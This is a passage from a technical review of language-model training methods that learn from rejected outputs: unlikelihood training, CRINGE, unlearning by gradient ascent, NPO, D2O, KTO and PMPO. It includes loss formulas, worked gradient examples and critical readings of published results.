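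Crowdworkers then chose the more natural of two continuations. With beam search, they preferred the model trained with both losses to the ordinary model in 41 of 50 comparisons. That preference fell to 59% when the ordinary model used nucleus sampling, which picks at random among the most likely tokens, and to 60% when a rule stopped it from repeating 4-grams. Neither of these two results was statistically significant. Other language researchers, who didn't know which model was which, preferred the unlikelihood model in 83% of 36 comparisons against nucleus sampling and 74% of 34 against the 4-gram rule. The improvement over the ordinary model with beam search is solid, but the evidence that unlikelihood training beats simpler fixes at generation time comes from a small sample of expert judgments.

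### From repetition to unwanted content

Repetition is a convenient target for unlikelihood training because a program can detect it. *Implicit Unlikelihood Training* (Lagutin, Gavrilov and Kalaidin, 2021) notes that negative candidates can be hard to construct for other faults, such as toxicity, where a classifier may score only the text as a whole. The paper adds a reinforcement learning reward for non-repetitive text, which needs no candidates. On the small version of GPT-2, this reduced repeated 4-grams in greedily decoded text from 5.6% to under 1%.

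Another option is to collect examples of bad replies and treat every token in them as a negative candidate. Li, Roller and colleagues did this in *Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training* (2019), using pairs of sentences that people had labelled as consistent, unrelated or contradictory. They trained the model normally on the consistent and unrelated pairs and used the unlikelihood loss on the contradictory ones. The feedback was unpaired, meaning that a bad reply did not need a matching good reply to the same prompt.

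Before this training, the model's perplexity was lower on contradictions (12.5) than on unrelated replies (36.7), probably because contradictions reuse many of the same words. When the two were compared, the unrelated reply had the lower perplexity only 18% of the time. After training, perplexity on contradictions was 248.9, and the unrelated reply had the lower perplexity 78% of the time. Perplexity on ordinary conversation rose only from 11.4 to 11.9.

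The model also learned to take context into account, not just to avoid a list of bad phrases. The perplexity of "I love running" rose from 25.5 to 226.9 after a speaker said they didn't like running, but fell from 26.2 to 3.1 after a speaker said they did.

Unlikelihood training also raised the perplexity of some acceptable replies. Those that followed logically from the prompt but came from other conversations went from 17.5 to 26.6. The effect on contradictions was weaker in full conversations, where their perplexity rose only from 35.9 to 63.5. These tests measure the probability the model assigns to sentences, which is not quite the same as whether it contradicts itself when it writes freely.

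### The CRINGE loss

A bad reply consists mostly of innocent tokens, and the unlikelihood loss says nothing about what should replace any of them. Adolphs, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *The CRINGE Loss*, addressed the second problem by asking the model for a substitute. For each token in a bad reply, the training program samples an alternative from the model's own $k$ most likely tokens, leaving out the bad one. If $s^-$ and $s^+$ are the logits of the bad token and the alternative, the loss is

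$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Cr}} = \log\big(1 + e^{\,s^- - s^+}\big)$$

A step lowers the bad token's logit and raises the alternative's by the same amount, in proportion to

$$\sigma(s^- - s^+) = \frac{p^-}{p^- + p^+}$$

The strength of the push therefore depends on the bad token's probability relative to the alternative's. If both have a probability of 1%, the factor is 0.5, whereas unlikelihood training would push with a strength of only 0.01. If the bad token's probability is still 1% but the alternative's is 50%, the factor is about 0.02, and training changes the pair very little.

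This resembles a pairwise loss, but the alternative is something the model was likely to write, and nobody has approved it. The method therefore works only if the model's other top choices are reasonable, which Adolphs and colleagues list among their assumptions. They also trained normally on good replies and, in the full method, repeated the process on the model's own replies after a classifier had labelled them as good or bad.

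They tested the loss on a 400-million-parameter chatbot. The table shows the percentage of replies to toxic prompts that one classifier judged safe, and the percentage of replies that another classifier judged free of contradictions.

| Training | Safe replies | Replies without contradictions |
|---|---|---|
| Original chatbot | 59.4% | 79.3% |
| Unlikelihood | 86.7% | 92.3% |
| CRINGE, one round | 94.5% | 95.3% |
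| CRINGE, repeated | 99.9% | 96.5% |

The fair comparison is between unlikelihood and one round of CRINGE, because unlikelihood did not get a second round. The 99.9% figure is also somewhat inflated, because the classifier that judged the replies had labelled the training data for the second round. But a separate safety test using a different tool supported the ranking.

On general conversation, where users had marked replies as good or bad, CRINGE scored only slightly higher than unlikelihood training for word overlap with human replies, at 17.8 versus 17.5. On topics absent from training, unlikelihood scored 18.5, one round of CRINGE 18.4 and the repeated version 17.8. CRINGE seems better at removing a specific fault, but these results give little evidence that it generalizes better to new topics.

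### The "unlikelihood" baseline in the DPO paper

Readers of the DPO paper may come away with a worse impression of unlikelihood. Rafailov and colleagues included a baseline of that name, with a loss that amounts to

$$-\log \pi(y^+ \mid x) + \alpha \log \pi(y^- \mid x)$$

Rafailov and colleagues used unlikelihood training in a test where models wrote positive film reviews, with $\alpha$ between 0.05 and 1. They left it out of their summarisation and dialogue experiments because the models it produced gave mostly meaningless responses. One summary of a forum post consisted of the word "girl" followed by "when" repeated dozens of times. They attributed this to minimising the rejected response's likelihood without constraint.

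The second term is gradient ascent on the whole rejected response, and nothing in the loss limits it. When a token in that response has a probability of 1%, the gradient pushing its logit down is still 99 times as large under this baseline as under the token-level loss, before weighting by $\alpha$. Training on the approved response only partly counteracts this, because the two responses soon diverge and their later tokens have different contexts.

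Applying the original formula to whole responses would not have worked either. The gradient of $-\log(1 - \pi(y^- \mid x))$ is the gradient of $\log \pi(y^- \mid x)$ multiplied by $\pi/(1-\pi)$. For a response of 100 tokens, each with a probability of one half, that factor is about $10^{-30}$, so the model would learn almost nothing. The token-level loss works because single tokens have probabilities large enough for the factor to matter. DPO solves the problem with its shared weight. The failed baseline is therefore good evidence against unbounded penalties, but it is little evidence about the loss of Welleck and colleagues.

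### Unlikelihood terms in 2026

Researchers have also tried unlikelihood during pretraining, and two methods from 2026 use it to improve mathematical reasoning. *Offline Exploration-Aware Fine-Tuning for Long-Chain Mathematical Reasoning* (Mu, Zeng et al., 2026) prepares models for reinforcement learning by fine-tuning them on 50,000 correct solutions to which they gave low probability. It then adds the token-level unlikelihood loss on 50,000 wrong solutions to which they gave high probability, where the loss has the strongest effect. The aim is to free probability for other approaches.

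The penalty contributed little. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model, ordinary fine-tuning gave an average accuracy of 20.2%, the surprising solutions alone gave 26.2%, and adding the penalty gave 25.6%. After reinforcement learning, the version with the penalty scored slightly higher than the version without it, 29.0% to 28.4%. For a 7-billion-parameter model, both versions scored 41.3%.

The penalty was also sensitive to its weight. Mu and colleagues used 0.0001, and tripling that lowered accuracy on one competition test from 35.4% to 26.7%. They warn that larger weights can make gradients explode. The formulas above don't support this for a single token, since no logit moves by more than $\eta p$ before weighting. A likelier problem is that most tokens in a wrong solution are routine algebra or punctuation, which are the tokens the model is most confident about.

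Pei, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Negative Self-Distillation*, designed their method around this difficulty. The model solves a problem and then writes itself a bad instruction for it, such as to reason carelessly. A frozen copy of the model computes the probability of each token in the solution with and without that instruction. Training penalises only tokens that the bad instruction made more likely, in proportion to the increase. The penalty is $1/(2-p)$, where $p$ is the token's probability, and comes from passing the unlikelihood loss through the logistic function. Its gradient with respect to the token's logit is $p(1-p)/(2-p)^2$, which peaks at $p = 2/3$ and falls to zero as $p$ approaches 0 or 1, so the penalty has little effect on near-certain tokens.

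This raised average scores across seven mathematical tests by 2.3 points for a model with 1.7 billion parameters, 7.5 points for one with 4 billion and 6.0 points for one with 8 billion. The training data contained no correct answers. When Pei and colleagues removed the KL term, training of the 4-billion-parameter model collapsed after about 120 steps, even with these limits on the penalty.

The models may not have learned to avoid flawed reasoning as such, because replacing the bad instruction with irrelevant Wikipedia articles worked nearly as well. The trained 4-billion-parameter model also used words such as "Wait" about twice as often, so the penalty may partly work by making the model slower to settle on an answer.

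## Training on rejected outputs alone

Unlikelihood training usually combines its penalty with ordinary training on good text. Several later methods drop the approved outputs and use only responses to avoid as labelled examples. These are easy to get because users report bad answers and testers look for them, whereas somebody has to write or choose a good answer. But a model that trains on nothing else tends to lose its ability to write. The methods that work well all add something to prevent this, such as unrelated text, a KL term or responses that the model generated itself. It is often unclear how much of the benefit comes from the rejected outputs and how much from these additions.

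Much of this research comes from machine unlearning, which tries to remove the influence of particular training data, such as private details or copyrighted books, without retraining the model from scratch. The same losses can also train a model to avoid a kind of response, though that is a different goal from forgetting a text.

### Gradient ascent with stabilising terms

Yao, Xu and Liu (2023), in *Large Language Model Unlearning*, proposed unlearning as an alternative to RLHF for developers with few resources. They argued that these developers should first stop a model from giving harmful answers, and only then try to make it give good ones, which means that a nonsensical reply to a harmful prompt counts as a success.

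Gradient ascent alone did not stop harmful answers without also ruining ordinary ones. In a trial on OPT-1.3B, a small open model, the loss on the harmful responses rose above 60 after about 200 batches, so the model gave those exact responses almost no probability. It still wrote harmful answers to harmful prompts, presumably because many other harmful wordings remained likely. After about 1,000 batches the harmful answers stopped, but the model produced blanks or gibberish instead, even for ordinary questions.

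Yao and colleagues therefore combined three terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \epsilon_1 \log \pi(y^- \mid x^-) \;-\; \epsilon_2 \log \pi(y^{\text{rand}} \mid x^-) \;+\; \epsilon_3 \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$$

The first term is gradient ascent on a harmful response $y^-$ to a harmful prompt $x^-$. The second is ordinary fine-tuning towards a fluent but unrelated response $y^{\text{rand}}$, such as the answer to another question. The third is a KL divergence between the original and trained models on normal questions, which grows when the trained model gives little probability to tokens that were likely under the original. This KL term preserved ordinary behaviour better than fine-tuning on normal answers did.

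The harmful examples came from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public dataset of questions and answers with safety labels, and the normal questions came from TruthfulQA, a test of factual accuracy. The table shows the results for OPT-1.3B on 200 training prompts and 200 unseen ones. Diversity is the share of distinct tokens in the output.

| Training | Harmful, training prompts | Harmful, unseen prompts | Diversity, unseen prompts |
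|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 47% | 53% | 0.804 |
| Full RLHF | 4% | 7.5% | 0.876 |
| Gradient ascent and KL | 1% | 3% | 0.101 |
| The same, plus random responses | 6% | 7% | 0.818 |
| The same, plus a fixed refusal | 1% | 3% | 0.816 |

Yao and colleagues conclude that unlearning can achieve a lower rate of harmful outputs than RLHF in about 2% of the computing time. The reduction in computing time is real, but full RLHF is a computationally heavy baseline, and they did not compare unlearning with DPO, which is simpler.

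The lower harmful rate is less impressive. It comes partly from the version without random responses, whose output was mostly a single repeated character. With random responses, the text stayed varied, but the model gave 14 harmful answers to the 200 unseen prompts, effectively the same as the 15 after RLHF. The version that clearly beat RLHF and still wrote readable text was trained to answer every harmful prompt with "I can't assist it", which is an approved output even though it costs nothing to collect.

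Nor did the random responses help every model. On Llama 2 7B, diversity on unseen prompts was 0.955 without them and 0.167 with them.

The low harmful rates on unseen prompts suggest that the training generalised beyond the examples. But these prompts came from the same dataset as the training prompts, while the normal questions came from a different one. A model that had only learned to give blank answers to anything in the style of the harmful dataset would have scored just as well. Yao and colleagues saw a related problem when the harmful and normal data had different formats, and they reduced it by using a question-and-answer format for both.

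### DPO without the approved half

Gradient ascent is destructive partly because its push never weakens. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, looked for a gentler penalty in DPO. They deleted the approved response from DPO's margin, which leaves

$$m = -\beta \log \frac{\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}$$

Putting this margin into $-\log \sigma(m)$ and multiplying by $2/\beta$ gives the loss for Negative Preference Optimization, or NPO:

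$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta} \log\left(1 + \left(\frac{\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

This is the loss DPO would have, up to scale, if the approved response's probability never changed. The 1 inside the logarithm keeps the loss from going below zero. Without it, the loss would fall without limit as the rejected response became less likely, as it does in gradient ascent.

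The gradient is the gradient-ascent gradient multiplied by a weight:

$$\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = W \, \nabla \log \pi(y^- \mid x), \qquad W = \frac{2\,\pi^{\beta}}{\pi^{\beta} + \pi_{\text{ref}}^{\beta}}$$

Both probabilities in $W$ are for the rejected response. At the start of training they are equal, so $W$ is 1 and NPO behaves exactly like gradient ascent. As the response becomes less likely, $W$ shrinks towards zero, and $\beta$ controls how quickly.

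| Fall in the response's log-probability | $W$ at $\beta = 0.01$ | $W$ at $\beta = 0.1$ | $W$ at $\beta = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.98 | 0.76 | 0.013 |
| 20 | 0.90 | 0.24 | <0.001 |
| 50 | 0.76 | 0.013 | <0.001 |

In the third row, at $\beta = 0.1$, the response is $e^{20}$, or about 485 million, times less likely than under the reference model. Raising that ratio to the power 0.1 gives $e^{-2}$, or 0.135, so the weight is $2 \times 0.135 / 1.135 = 0.24$, and training still pushes the response down at about a quarter of the initial strength. A response of 100 tokens becomes this much less likely when each token loses only about 18% of its probability. A small $\beta$ keeps the penalty from fading after such a modest change.

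NPO weights its penalty by comparing the response's probability under the model being trained with its probability under the reference model. The penalty therefore starts at full strength whatever the response's length, which is not true of unlikelihood applied to whole responses. For a single rejected response, the weight slows the fall in its probability but doesn't change which other responses gain the probability it loses.

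### How much slower the collapse is

Suppose a full-strength step always lowers the rejected response's log-probability by 1. Gradient ascent then lowers it by 100 after 100 steps and by 10,000 after 10,000 steps. NPO with $\beta = 0.1$ lowers it by about 29 after 100 steps and about 76 after 10,000.

Zhang and colleagues proved a version of this for logistic regression, a simple classifier with two possible answers. The model's distance from its starting point grows in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only with the logarithm of that number under NPO. The proof assumes the examples are nearly unrelated to one another, which is unlikely for responses that share a language and a topic.

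Even in this setting, NPO training has no natural stopping point, because its loss reaches zero only when the rejected response has zero probability. The loss uses a reference model only to measure how far the rejected response's probability has fallen, so nothing in it keeps the rest of the model's behaviour close to the reference. A KL term would do that, and PMPO, a later preference method, relies on one when it trains on rejected outputs alone.

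### Forgetting fictional authors

Zhang and colleagues tested NPO on TOFU, a benchmark with 20 question-answer pairs about each of 200 authors whom GPT-4 invented. They first trained Llama-2-7B-chat on all the authors, then tried to make it forget 1%, 5% or 10% of them. Because the authors are fictional, a second model trained only on the remaining authors shows what successful forgetting would look like.

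The main score comes from a statistical test of whether the two models differ in how strongly they favour correct over incorrect answers about the forgotten authors. Zhang and colleagues counted a p-value above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting. This standard is fairly lenient, because finding no clear difference doesn't prove that the models behave alike. A separate utility score covers the remaining authors, real authors and general knowledge.

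When the goal was to forget 1% of the authors, gradient ascent reached its best score at the sixth step and then deteriorated quickly. Zhang and colleagues found no pattern that would let a developer predict when to stop. At 5%, only versions of NPO passed the 0.05 threshold. At 10%, only NPO with a retain loss passed while keeping most of the model's utility. The retain loss is the ordinary fine-tuning loss on the authors that the model should remember.

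Zhang and colleagues found that raising the weight of the retain loss from 0 to 2 improved forgetting as well as utility, although a trade-off between the two might be expected. Forgetting got worse only at higher weights. They suspect that the retain loss preserves the general form of an answer while NPO removes the specific facts. The combined training then produces fluent sentences with the wrong details, as the comparison model does when asked about authors it has never seen.

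The method also passed the threshold when forgetting 50% and 90% of the authors, with the retain loss weighted at 5 and 12 times the NPO term. These runs, which forgot the largest shares of authors, gave far more weight to the text to keep than to the text to reject.

TOFU may make this look easier than it would be elsewhere. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) reports that the benchmark contains spurious correlations between the authors a model is meant to forget and those it is meant to remember. Training on one group can therefore change the model's behavior on the other for reasons largely unrelated to forgetting.

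The experiment also included DPO, with "I don't know" as the approved response and the true answer as the rejected one. The DPO models tended to give such responses to questions about common knowledge too. NPO with a retain loss avoided this, so in this experiment the rejected answers worked better without an approved response. But the approved response was a stock phrase, and the result might have been different with a good answer to each question. NPO's fluent but wrong answers would also be a poor outcome in ordinary preference training, where a confident wrong answer can be worse than admitting ignorance.

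More recently, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined where NPO moves the model in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*. They trained Llama 3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters to forget 5% of the TOFU authors, then collected the final model's responses to held-out prompts. They calculated that the NPO update at every saved stage of training made those responses more likely. NPO therefore seems to move the model steadily towards particular alternatives, even though the training data contains none. This fits the earlier analysis of squeezing, but it does not show that the alternatives are good.

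### How later unlearning research rates NPO

NPO has become a standard baseline, and researchers still credit it with slowing the collapse that gradient ascent causes. *H2DF* (2026) also describes NPO this way, but cites follow-up research in which apparent forgetting did not hold up under stronger tests. Its method sets a target range for the loss on the examples to be forgotten, which provides the stopping point that NPO lacks.

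The best-known revision of NPO is SimNPO, from *Simplicity Prevails* (2024). It drops the comparison with the reference model and uses the response's average log-probability per token instead. On WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge, both methods scored 0.74 for forgetting, but SimNPO scored higher for keeping other abilities (0.48 against 0.44). RMU, which disrupts the model's internal activations in three layers instead of penalising its outputs, scored lower for forgetting (0.68) but higher for keeping other abilities (0.57).

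*OpenUnlearning* (2025) compared eight methods on TOFU and ranked SimNPO first, though combining the scores differently gives a very different ranking. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) tested 12 methods on WMDP and found SimNPO the strongest of those that push the model away from its original outputs.

SimNPO succeeds without a reference model, so the retain loss is more likely than the reference model to be what keeps these methods stable. *TULIP* (2026) uses the same retain loss for both NPO and SimNPO, and *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) adds one to NPO to improve stability. *CiPO* (2026), a method for models that reason at length before answering, brings back approved outputs. It generates an alternative line of reasoning and answer for each question, then trains the model to prefer these to its own current response.

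### Using the model's own responses as anchors

Duan, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Negating Negatives*, applied the idea to harmful answers instead of facts. They wanted to drop human-approved responses because they considered those labels unreliable. In 47% of the pairs in PKU-SafeRLHF, both responses were unsafe, so the approved response was merely less bad. Both were safe in another 16%, and only the remaining 37% paired a safe response with an unsafe one.

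They also ran a toxicity classifier on the approved responses in PKU-SafeRLHF and in HH, another public preference dataset. It flagged about 34% of the responses in one dataset and 8% in the other, though the two figures are swapped between the paper's table and its text. Training towards the flagged responses would reinforce some of the behaviour that developers want to remove.

Their method, Distributional Dispreference Optimization or D2O, replaces the approved response with $K$ responses that the model generated itself. With a single reference model, as in the main experiments, the loss is

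$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{D2O}} = -\log \sigma\left( \frac{\beta}{K} \sum_{i=1}^{K} \log \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid x)} \;-\; \alpha \log \frac{\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)} \right)$$

The generated responses $y_i$ act as anchors. Training raises their average log-probability and lowers the log-probability of the rejected response, so the model still trains on fluent answers to the same prompts. Averaging also limits the damage from a bad anchor. Duan and colleagues used 11 anchors for each prompt and set $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to 0.1, so each anchor received one eleventh as much weight as the rejected response.

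If $K$ is 1 and $\alpha$ equals $\beta$, D2O is DPO with a generated response in the approved position. D2O meets the definition of a negative-only objective because its only human labels are rejections. But its loss doesn't separate the two signals, since the anchors and the rejected response share one weight, as the two responses do in DPO.

The main experiment used Alpaca-7B and 14,016 prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF. One reward model scored harmfulness and another scored helpfulness. GPT-4, instructed to put harmlessness first, also compared each model's answers with Alpaca's.

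| Training | Harmfulness | Helpfulness | Wins against Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Alpaca-7B) | 1.36 | −11.86 | |
| Gradient ascent | 1.21 | −12.01 | 20.1% |
| DPO, 14,016 human-labelled pairs | −1.02 | −13.39 | 32.4% |
| DPO, all 297,394 human-labelled pairs | −3.16 | −13.28 | 40.2% |
| DPO, human rejections and generated anchors | −2.97 | −11.88 | 52.4% |
| D2O | −4.27 | −13.17 | 61.8% |

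D2O reduced harmfulness more than DPO trained on about 21 times as many pairs. Two human raters compared answers to 200 prompts and also found D2O's answers the least harmful, and about as helpful as those from DPO trained on the full data. Averaging the anchors seems to have mattered, since DPO trained on the same rejections and anchors reached only −2.97.

Gradient ascent is a weaker comparison than it appears, because it seems to have barely changed the model. Duan and colleagues attribute its poor result to catastrophic unlearning, but the trained model nearly matched Alpaca on helpfulness and on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge (38.63 compared with 38.61). Yao and colleagues had found that gradient ascent needs to continue long after the loss looks high enough.

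D2O's improvement also came with a drop in helpfulness from −11.86 to −13.17, which Duan and colleagues acknowledge as a significant loss. DPO with the same anchors kept helpfulness at −11.88, so a developer who cared about both scores might reasonably have chosen that model instead.

### Whether "negative-only" is the right description

*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026), which argues for building safety on prohibitions, cites both NPO and D2O as evidence that negative-only or negative-weighted training works. But Duan and colleagues generated D2O's anchors by putting one of 11 moral instructions, such as a request to avoid anything dangerous, illegal or socially biased, before each prompt, so the anchors were not ordinary samples from the model. They removed the instructions for training and testing but kept the responses. The training data contained 154,176 of these generated responses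 and 14,016 rejected ones.

Several of the paper's other runs help to show what each ingredient contributed.

| Human rejections | Generated anchors | Harmfulness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | None | 1.36 | −11.86 |
| Yes | None | −0.91 | −13.49 |
| No | With moral instructions | −1.44 | −13.53 |
| Yes | Without moral instructions | 1.09 | −12.45 |
| Yes | With moral instructions | −4.27 | −13.17 |

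Without the moral instructions, D2O barely improved on the original model. It did worse than training with no anchors, probably because Alpaca's ordinary answers to these prompts were often harmful and the loss made those answers more likely. An anchor therefore has to be better than the model's usual behaviour. The instructions make it better, and they are a human description of a good answer, even though nobody labelled the answers themselves.

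Training on rejections alone still reduced harmfulness considerably. The method in the second row uses the NPO loss, apart from a constant factor, with no retain loss. It reached −0.91, close to the −1.02 that DPO achieved with human-labelled pairs. On this dataset, adding the human-approved responses to the rejections made almost no difference to harmfulness. This supports the complaint about noisy approved labels, though it is weaker evidence about datasets with better ones.

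The third row is ordinary fine-tuning on the anchors. It reduced harmfulness slightly more than training on the rejections did, but the model's MMLU score dropped from 38.61 to 27.03. Because that run used a different loss and a much higher learning rate, the table doesn't show exactly how much the rejections and the anchors each contributed to the full result. It does suggest that they contributed about equally and that both were necessary.

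The rejected labels are also noisy. The toxicity classifier flagged 46.7% of the responses that people had marked unsafe, compared with 40.7% of the whole dataset, a small difference given that the rejected labels are supposed to be the reliable ones. Duan and colleagues left the effect of this noise to later research.

Another experiment, on the 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-3-mini, used better anchors: the model's own corrected answers, which GPT-4o checked for quality. Compared with ordinary D2O, harmfulness barely changed, from −15.13 to −15.35, but helpfulness rose from −2.16 to 0.78. In this case, good examples mainly made the model more helpful, while its harm score was already close to the lowest any method reached.

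Fine-tuning Phi-3-mini on the ordinary anchors, with no rejected outputs, gave scores of −15.50 for harmfulness and −0.80 for helpfulness, beating standard D2O on both. Fine-tuning on the human-approved responses raised the harmfulness score from −14.93 to 0.96. The quality of the approved examples mattered far more here than the presence of rejected ones.

The name "negative-only" can mislead in other research too. In *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026), the variant with that name gave the best balance of safety and general ability. It used only statements describing bad traits, but trained the model to disagree with them. Because disagreement is a desired response, the training signal was not negative.

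These safety experiments all used small models released between 2022 and 2024, and the models with little or no safety training improved most. Phi-3-mini had already gone through supervised fine-tuning and DPO, and D2O lowered its harmfulness score only from −14.93 to −15.13. On Qwen2-1.5B, which Duan and colleagues had trained only to follow instructions, D2O lowered the score from 5.61 to −3.81. The large improvements on Alpaca are therefore a poor guide to how much D2O would help current models, which have had far more safety training than Phi-3-mini.

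## Separate terms for approval and rejection in one loss

Methods that train on rejections alone need something to replace the missing good examples. A developer who also has approved outputs can give approvals and rejections separate terms in the loss, then raise, lower or remove the weight on either term. KTO and PMPO work this way and don't need pairs. Several fixes to DPO keep the pairs but limit how much the rejected response can affect training.

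### Weighting single outputs with KTO

Ethayarajh and colleagues based Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) on prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people judge uncertain outcomes. In that theory, people see an outcome as a gain or a loss relative to a reference point, care less about each additional dollar, and weigh losses more heavily than gains of the same size.

KTO applies this idea to single labelled outputs. Let $d$ be the amount by which training has raised an output's log-probability:

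$$d = \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The value of the output is then

$$v = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\, \sigma\big(\beta(d - z_0)\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is approved} \\ \lambda_U\, \sigma\big(\beta(z_0 - d)\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is rejected} \end{cases}$$

and the loss is the average of $\lambda_D - v$ over approved outputs and $\lambda_U - v$ over rejected ones. The two weights, $\lambda_D$ for desirable and $\lambda_U$ for undesirable outputs, replace the single loss-aversion number in prospect theory.

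The reference point $z_0$ is the KL divergence between the trained model and the reference model. An approved output therefore counts as a gain only if its log-probability has risen by more than $z_0$. Computing $z_0$ exactly would require slow sampling, so the training program estimates it. The program pairs each prompt with the response to a different prompt in the same batch, averages $d$ over these mismatched pairs, and replaces a negative average with zero.

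The push on a rejected output is proportional to

$$\lambda_U\, \beta\, \sigma\big(\beta(d - z_0)\big)\Big(1 - \sigma\big(\beta(d - z_0)\big)\Big)$$

With $\beta = 0.1$ and $z_0 = 0$, the push falls to 42% of its initial strength once the output has lost 20 units of log-probability, and to 3% after 50. NPO's push also fades as the rejected output becomes less likely, but KTO's fades when the output becomes much more likely as well. Ethayarajh and colleagues point out that this makes KTO ignore examples that may be mislabelled, at the risk of also ignoring examples that are merely hard to learn, and these could include examples of a bad habit that is hard to train away.

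The KTO paper recommends choosing the weights so that the approved outputs carry between 1 and 1.5 times the total weight of the rejected ones. With one approved output for every ten rejected ones, and $\lambda_U$ set to 1, $\lambda_D$ should be between 10 and 15. In the paper's main test of unbalanced data, Llama-7B trained with 90% of the approved outputs discarded and $\lambda_D$ set to 13.33 still did better than a model trained with DPO on the full dataset. This shows that a few approved outputs can be enough when each counts for more, but not that rejections can replace them, because the remaining approvals still had a third more total weight than the rejections. *MR-Align* (2025), a method for making reasoning models more factual, builds on KTO and cites its robustness to unbalanced labels.

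Another test trained KTO on only one output for each prompt in OpenAssistant, a public dataset of conversations, which left it with 72% less data than DPO. GPT-4 compared the answers of the trained Mistral-7B models with those in the dataset. The KTO model won 63.1% of comparisons and the DPO model won 60.0%. This is good evidence that KTO can learn from unpaired outputs, but the margin of error was almost four points for each model, so it is weak evidence that KTO beats DPO.

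Further runs changed parts of the loss. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on UltraFeedback and tested it on GSM8K (grade-school maths problems) and BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning tasks).

| Training | GSM8K | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 39.0 | 46.3 |
| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 |
| KTO | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| KTO without the reference point | 49.5 | 49.0 |
| KTO with a linear value function | 42.0 | 6.1 |
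| KTO with $\lambda_D = 0.5$ | 47.0 | 30.5 |
| KTO with $\lambda_D = 2$ | 43.0 | 45.3 |

The linear version's gradient never shrinks, so it amounts to ordinary fine-tuning on approved outputs plus gradient ascent on rejected ones, and its score on BIG-Bench Hard falls to 6.1. Giving rejections twice the weight of approvals, by setting $\lambda_D$ to 0.5, also lowered the score on that test severely. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that weighting rejections more heavily might still suit tasks such as preventing toxic output, where avoiding the worst case matters more than producing the best answer.

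### Deriving the rejected term in PMPO

KTO uses the KL divergence only to set the reference point. Training doesn't differentiate through $z_0$, so nothing in the loss directly penalises the model for drifting from the reference model. In *Learning from Negative Feedback, or Positive Feedback or Both*, Abdolmaleki, Piot and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) present a loss that includes this penalty. They call the method PMPO because it adapts MPO, an earlier reinforcement learning algorithm, to preferences.

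The derivation starts with a model to imitate. Let $s(y)$ be the probability that a response to some prompt succeeds. If one takes the reference model's responses and keeps each with probability $s(y)$, the result is a better distribution, proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,s(y)$. Training the model to match it means maximising

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[s(y) \log \pi(y)\big]$$

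When the labels are only approved or rejected, training with this loss is the same as ordinary fine-tuning on the approved responses, because rejected responses have $s(y) = 0$ and add nothing to the loss.

To bring them back, Abdolmaleki and colleagues wrote the chance of success as one minus the chance of failure, $s(y) = 1 - f(y)$. The same quantity then splits in two:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\log \pi(y)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[f(y) \log \pi(y)\big]$$

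The first part comes from the 1, and it equals $-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$ plus a constant. The second part lowers the probability of failures. If $P_F$ is the share of the reference model's responses that fail, dividing everything by $P_F$ gives

$$-\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \text{rejected}}\big[\log \pi(y)\big] - \frac{1}{P_F}\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$$

The KL term appears only on the rejected side because rejected responses identify good ones only indirectly, as whatever else the reference model would have written. The loss therefore has to include the reference model's other outputs. Approved responses don't need this term because the model can learn what to write from them directly.

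In the earlier four-token example, the tokens A, B, C and D had probabilities of 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, and D was rejected. Here $P_F$ is 0.05, so the KL term has a weight of 20. The optimal solution removes D and gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.526, 0.316 and 0.158, which keeps their original proportions. By contrast, five steps of gradient ascent raised A to 0.925. With a weight of 40, D keeps a probability of about 0.026. With any weight below 20, the objective improves without limit as D's probability approaches zero, and the problem of gradient ascent returns.

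The right weight, $1/P_F$, depends on how often the model fails. If one response in a thousand fails, the weight is 1,000. In practice, Abdolmaleki and colleagues replace $1/P_F$ with a constant $\beta$. A developer has to tune $\beta$, and no single value can be exactly right for every prompt. The argument also assumes that the rejected responses came from the reference model, so it doesn't cover reports of bad answers from some other model.

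The full objective, which training maximises, combines both signals:

$$\alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \text{approved}}\big[\log \pi(y)\big] - (1 - \alpha)\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \text{rejected}}\big[\log \pi(y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$$

Setting $\alpha$ to 1 uses only approvals, and setting it to 0 uses only rejections.

### Robot control and language experiments with PMPO

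Abdolmaleki and colleagues first tried the method on simulated control tasks, such as making a humanoid figure run. At each step the current model proposed four actions, and a separate network estimated the future reward of each. The two actions with the highest estimates were labelled as approved and the other two as rejected. Training on rejections alone performed well, but only when $\beta$ was above 1. Without the KL term, it could quickly collapse. Training on approvals alone worked about equally well at every value of $\beta$ they tried.

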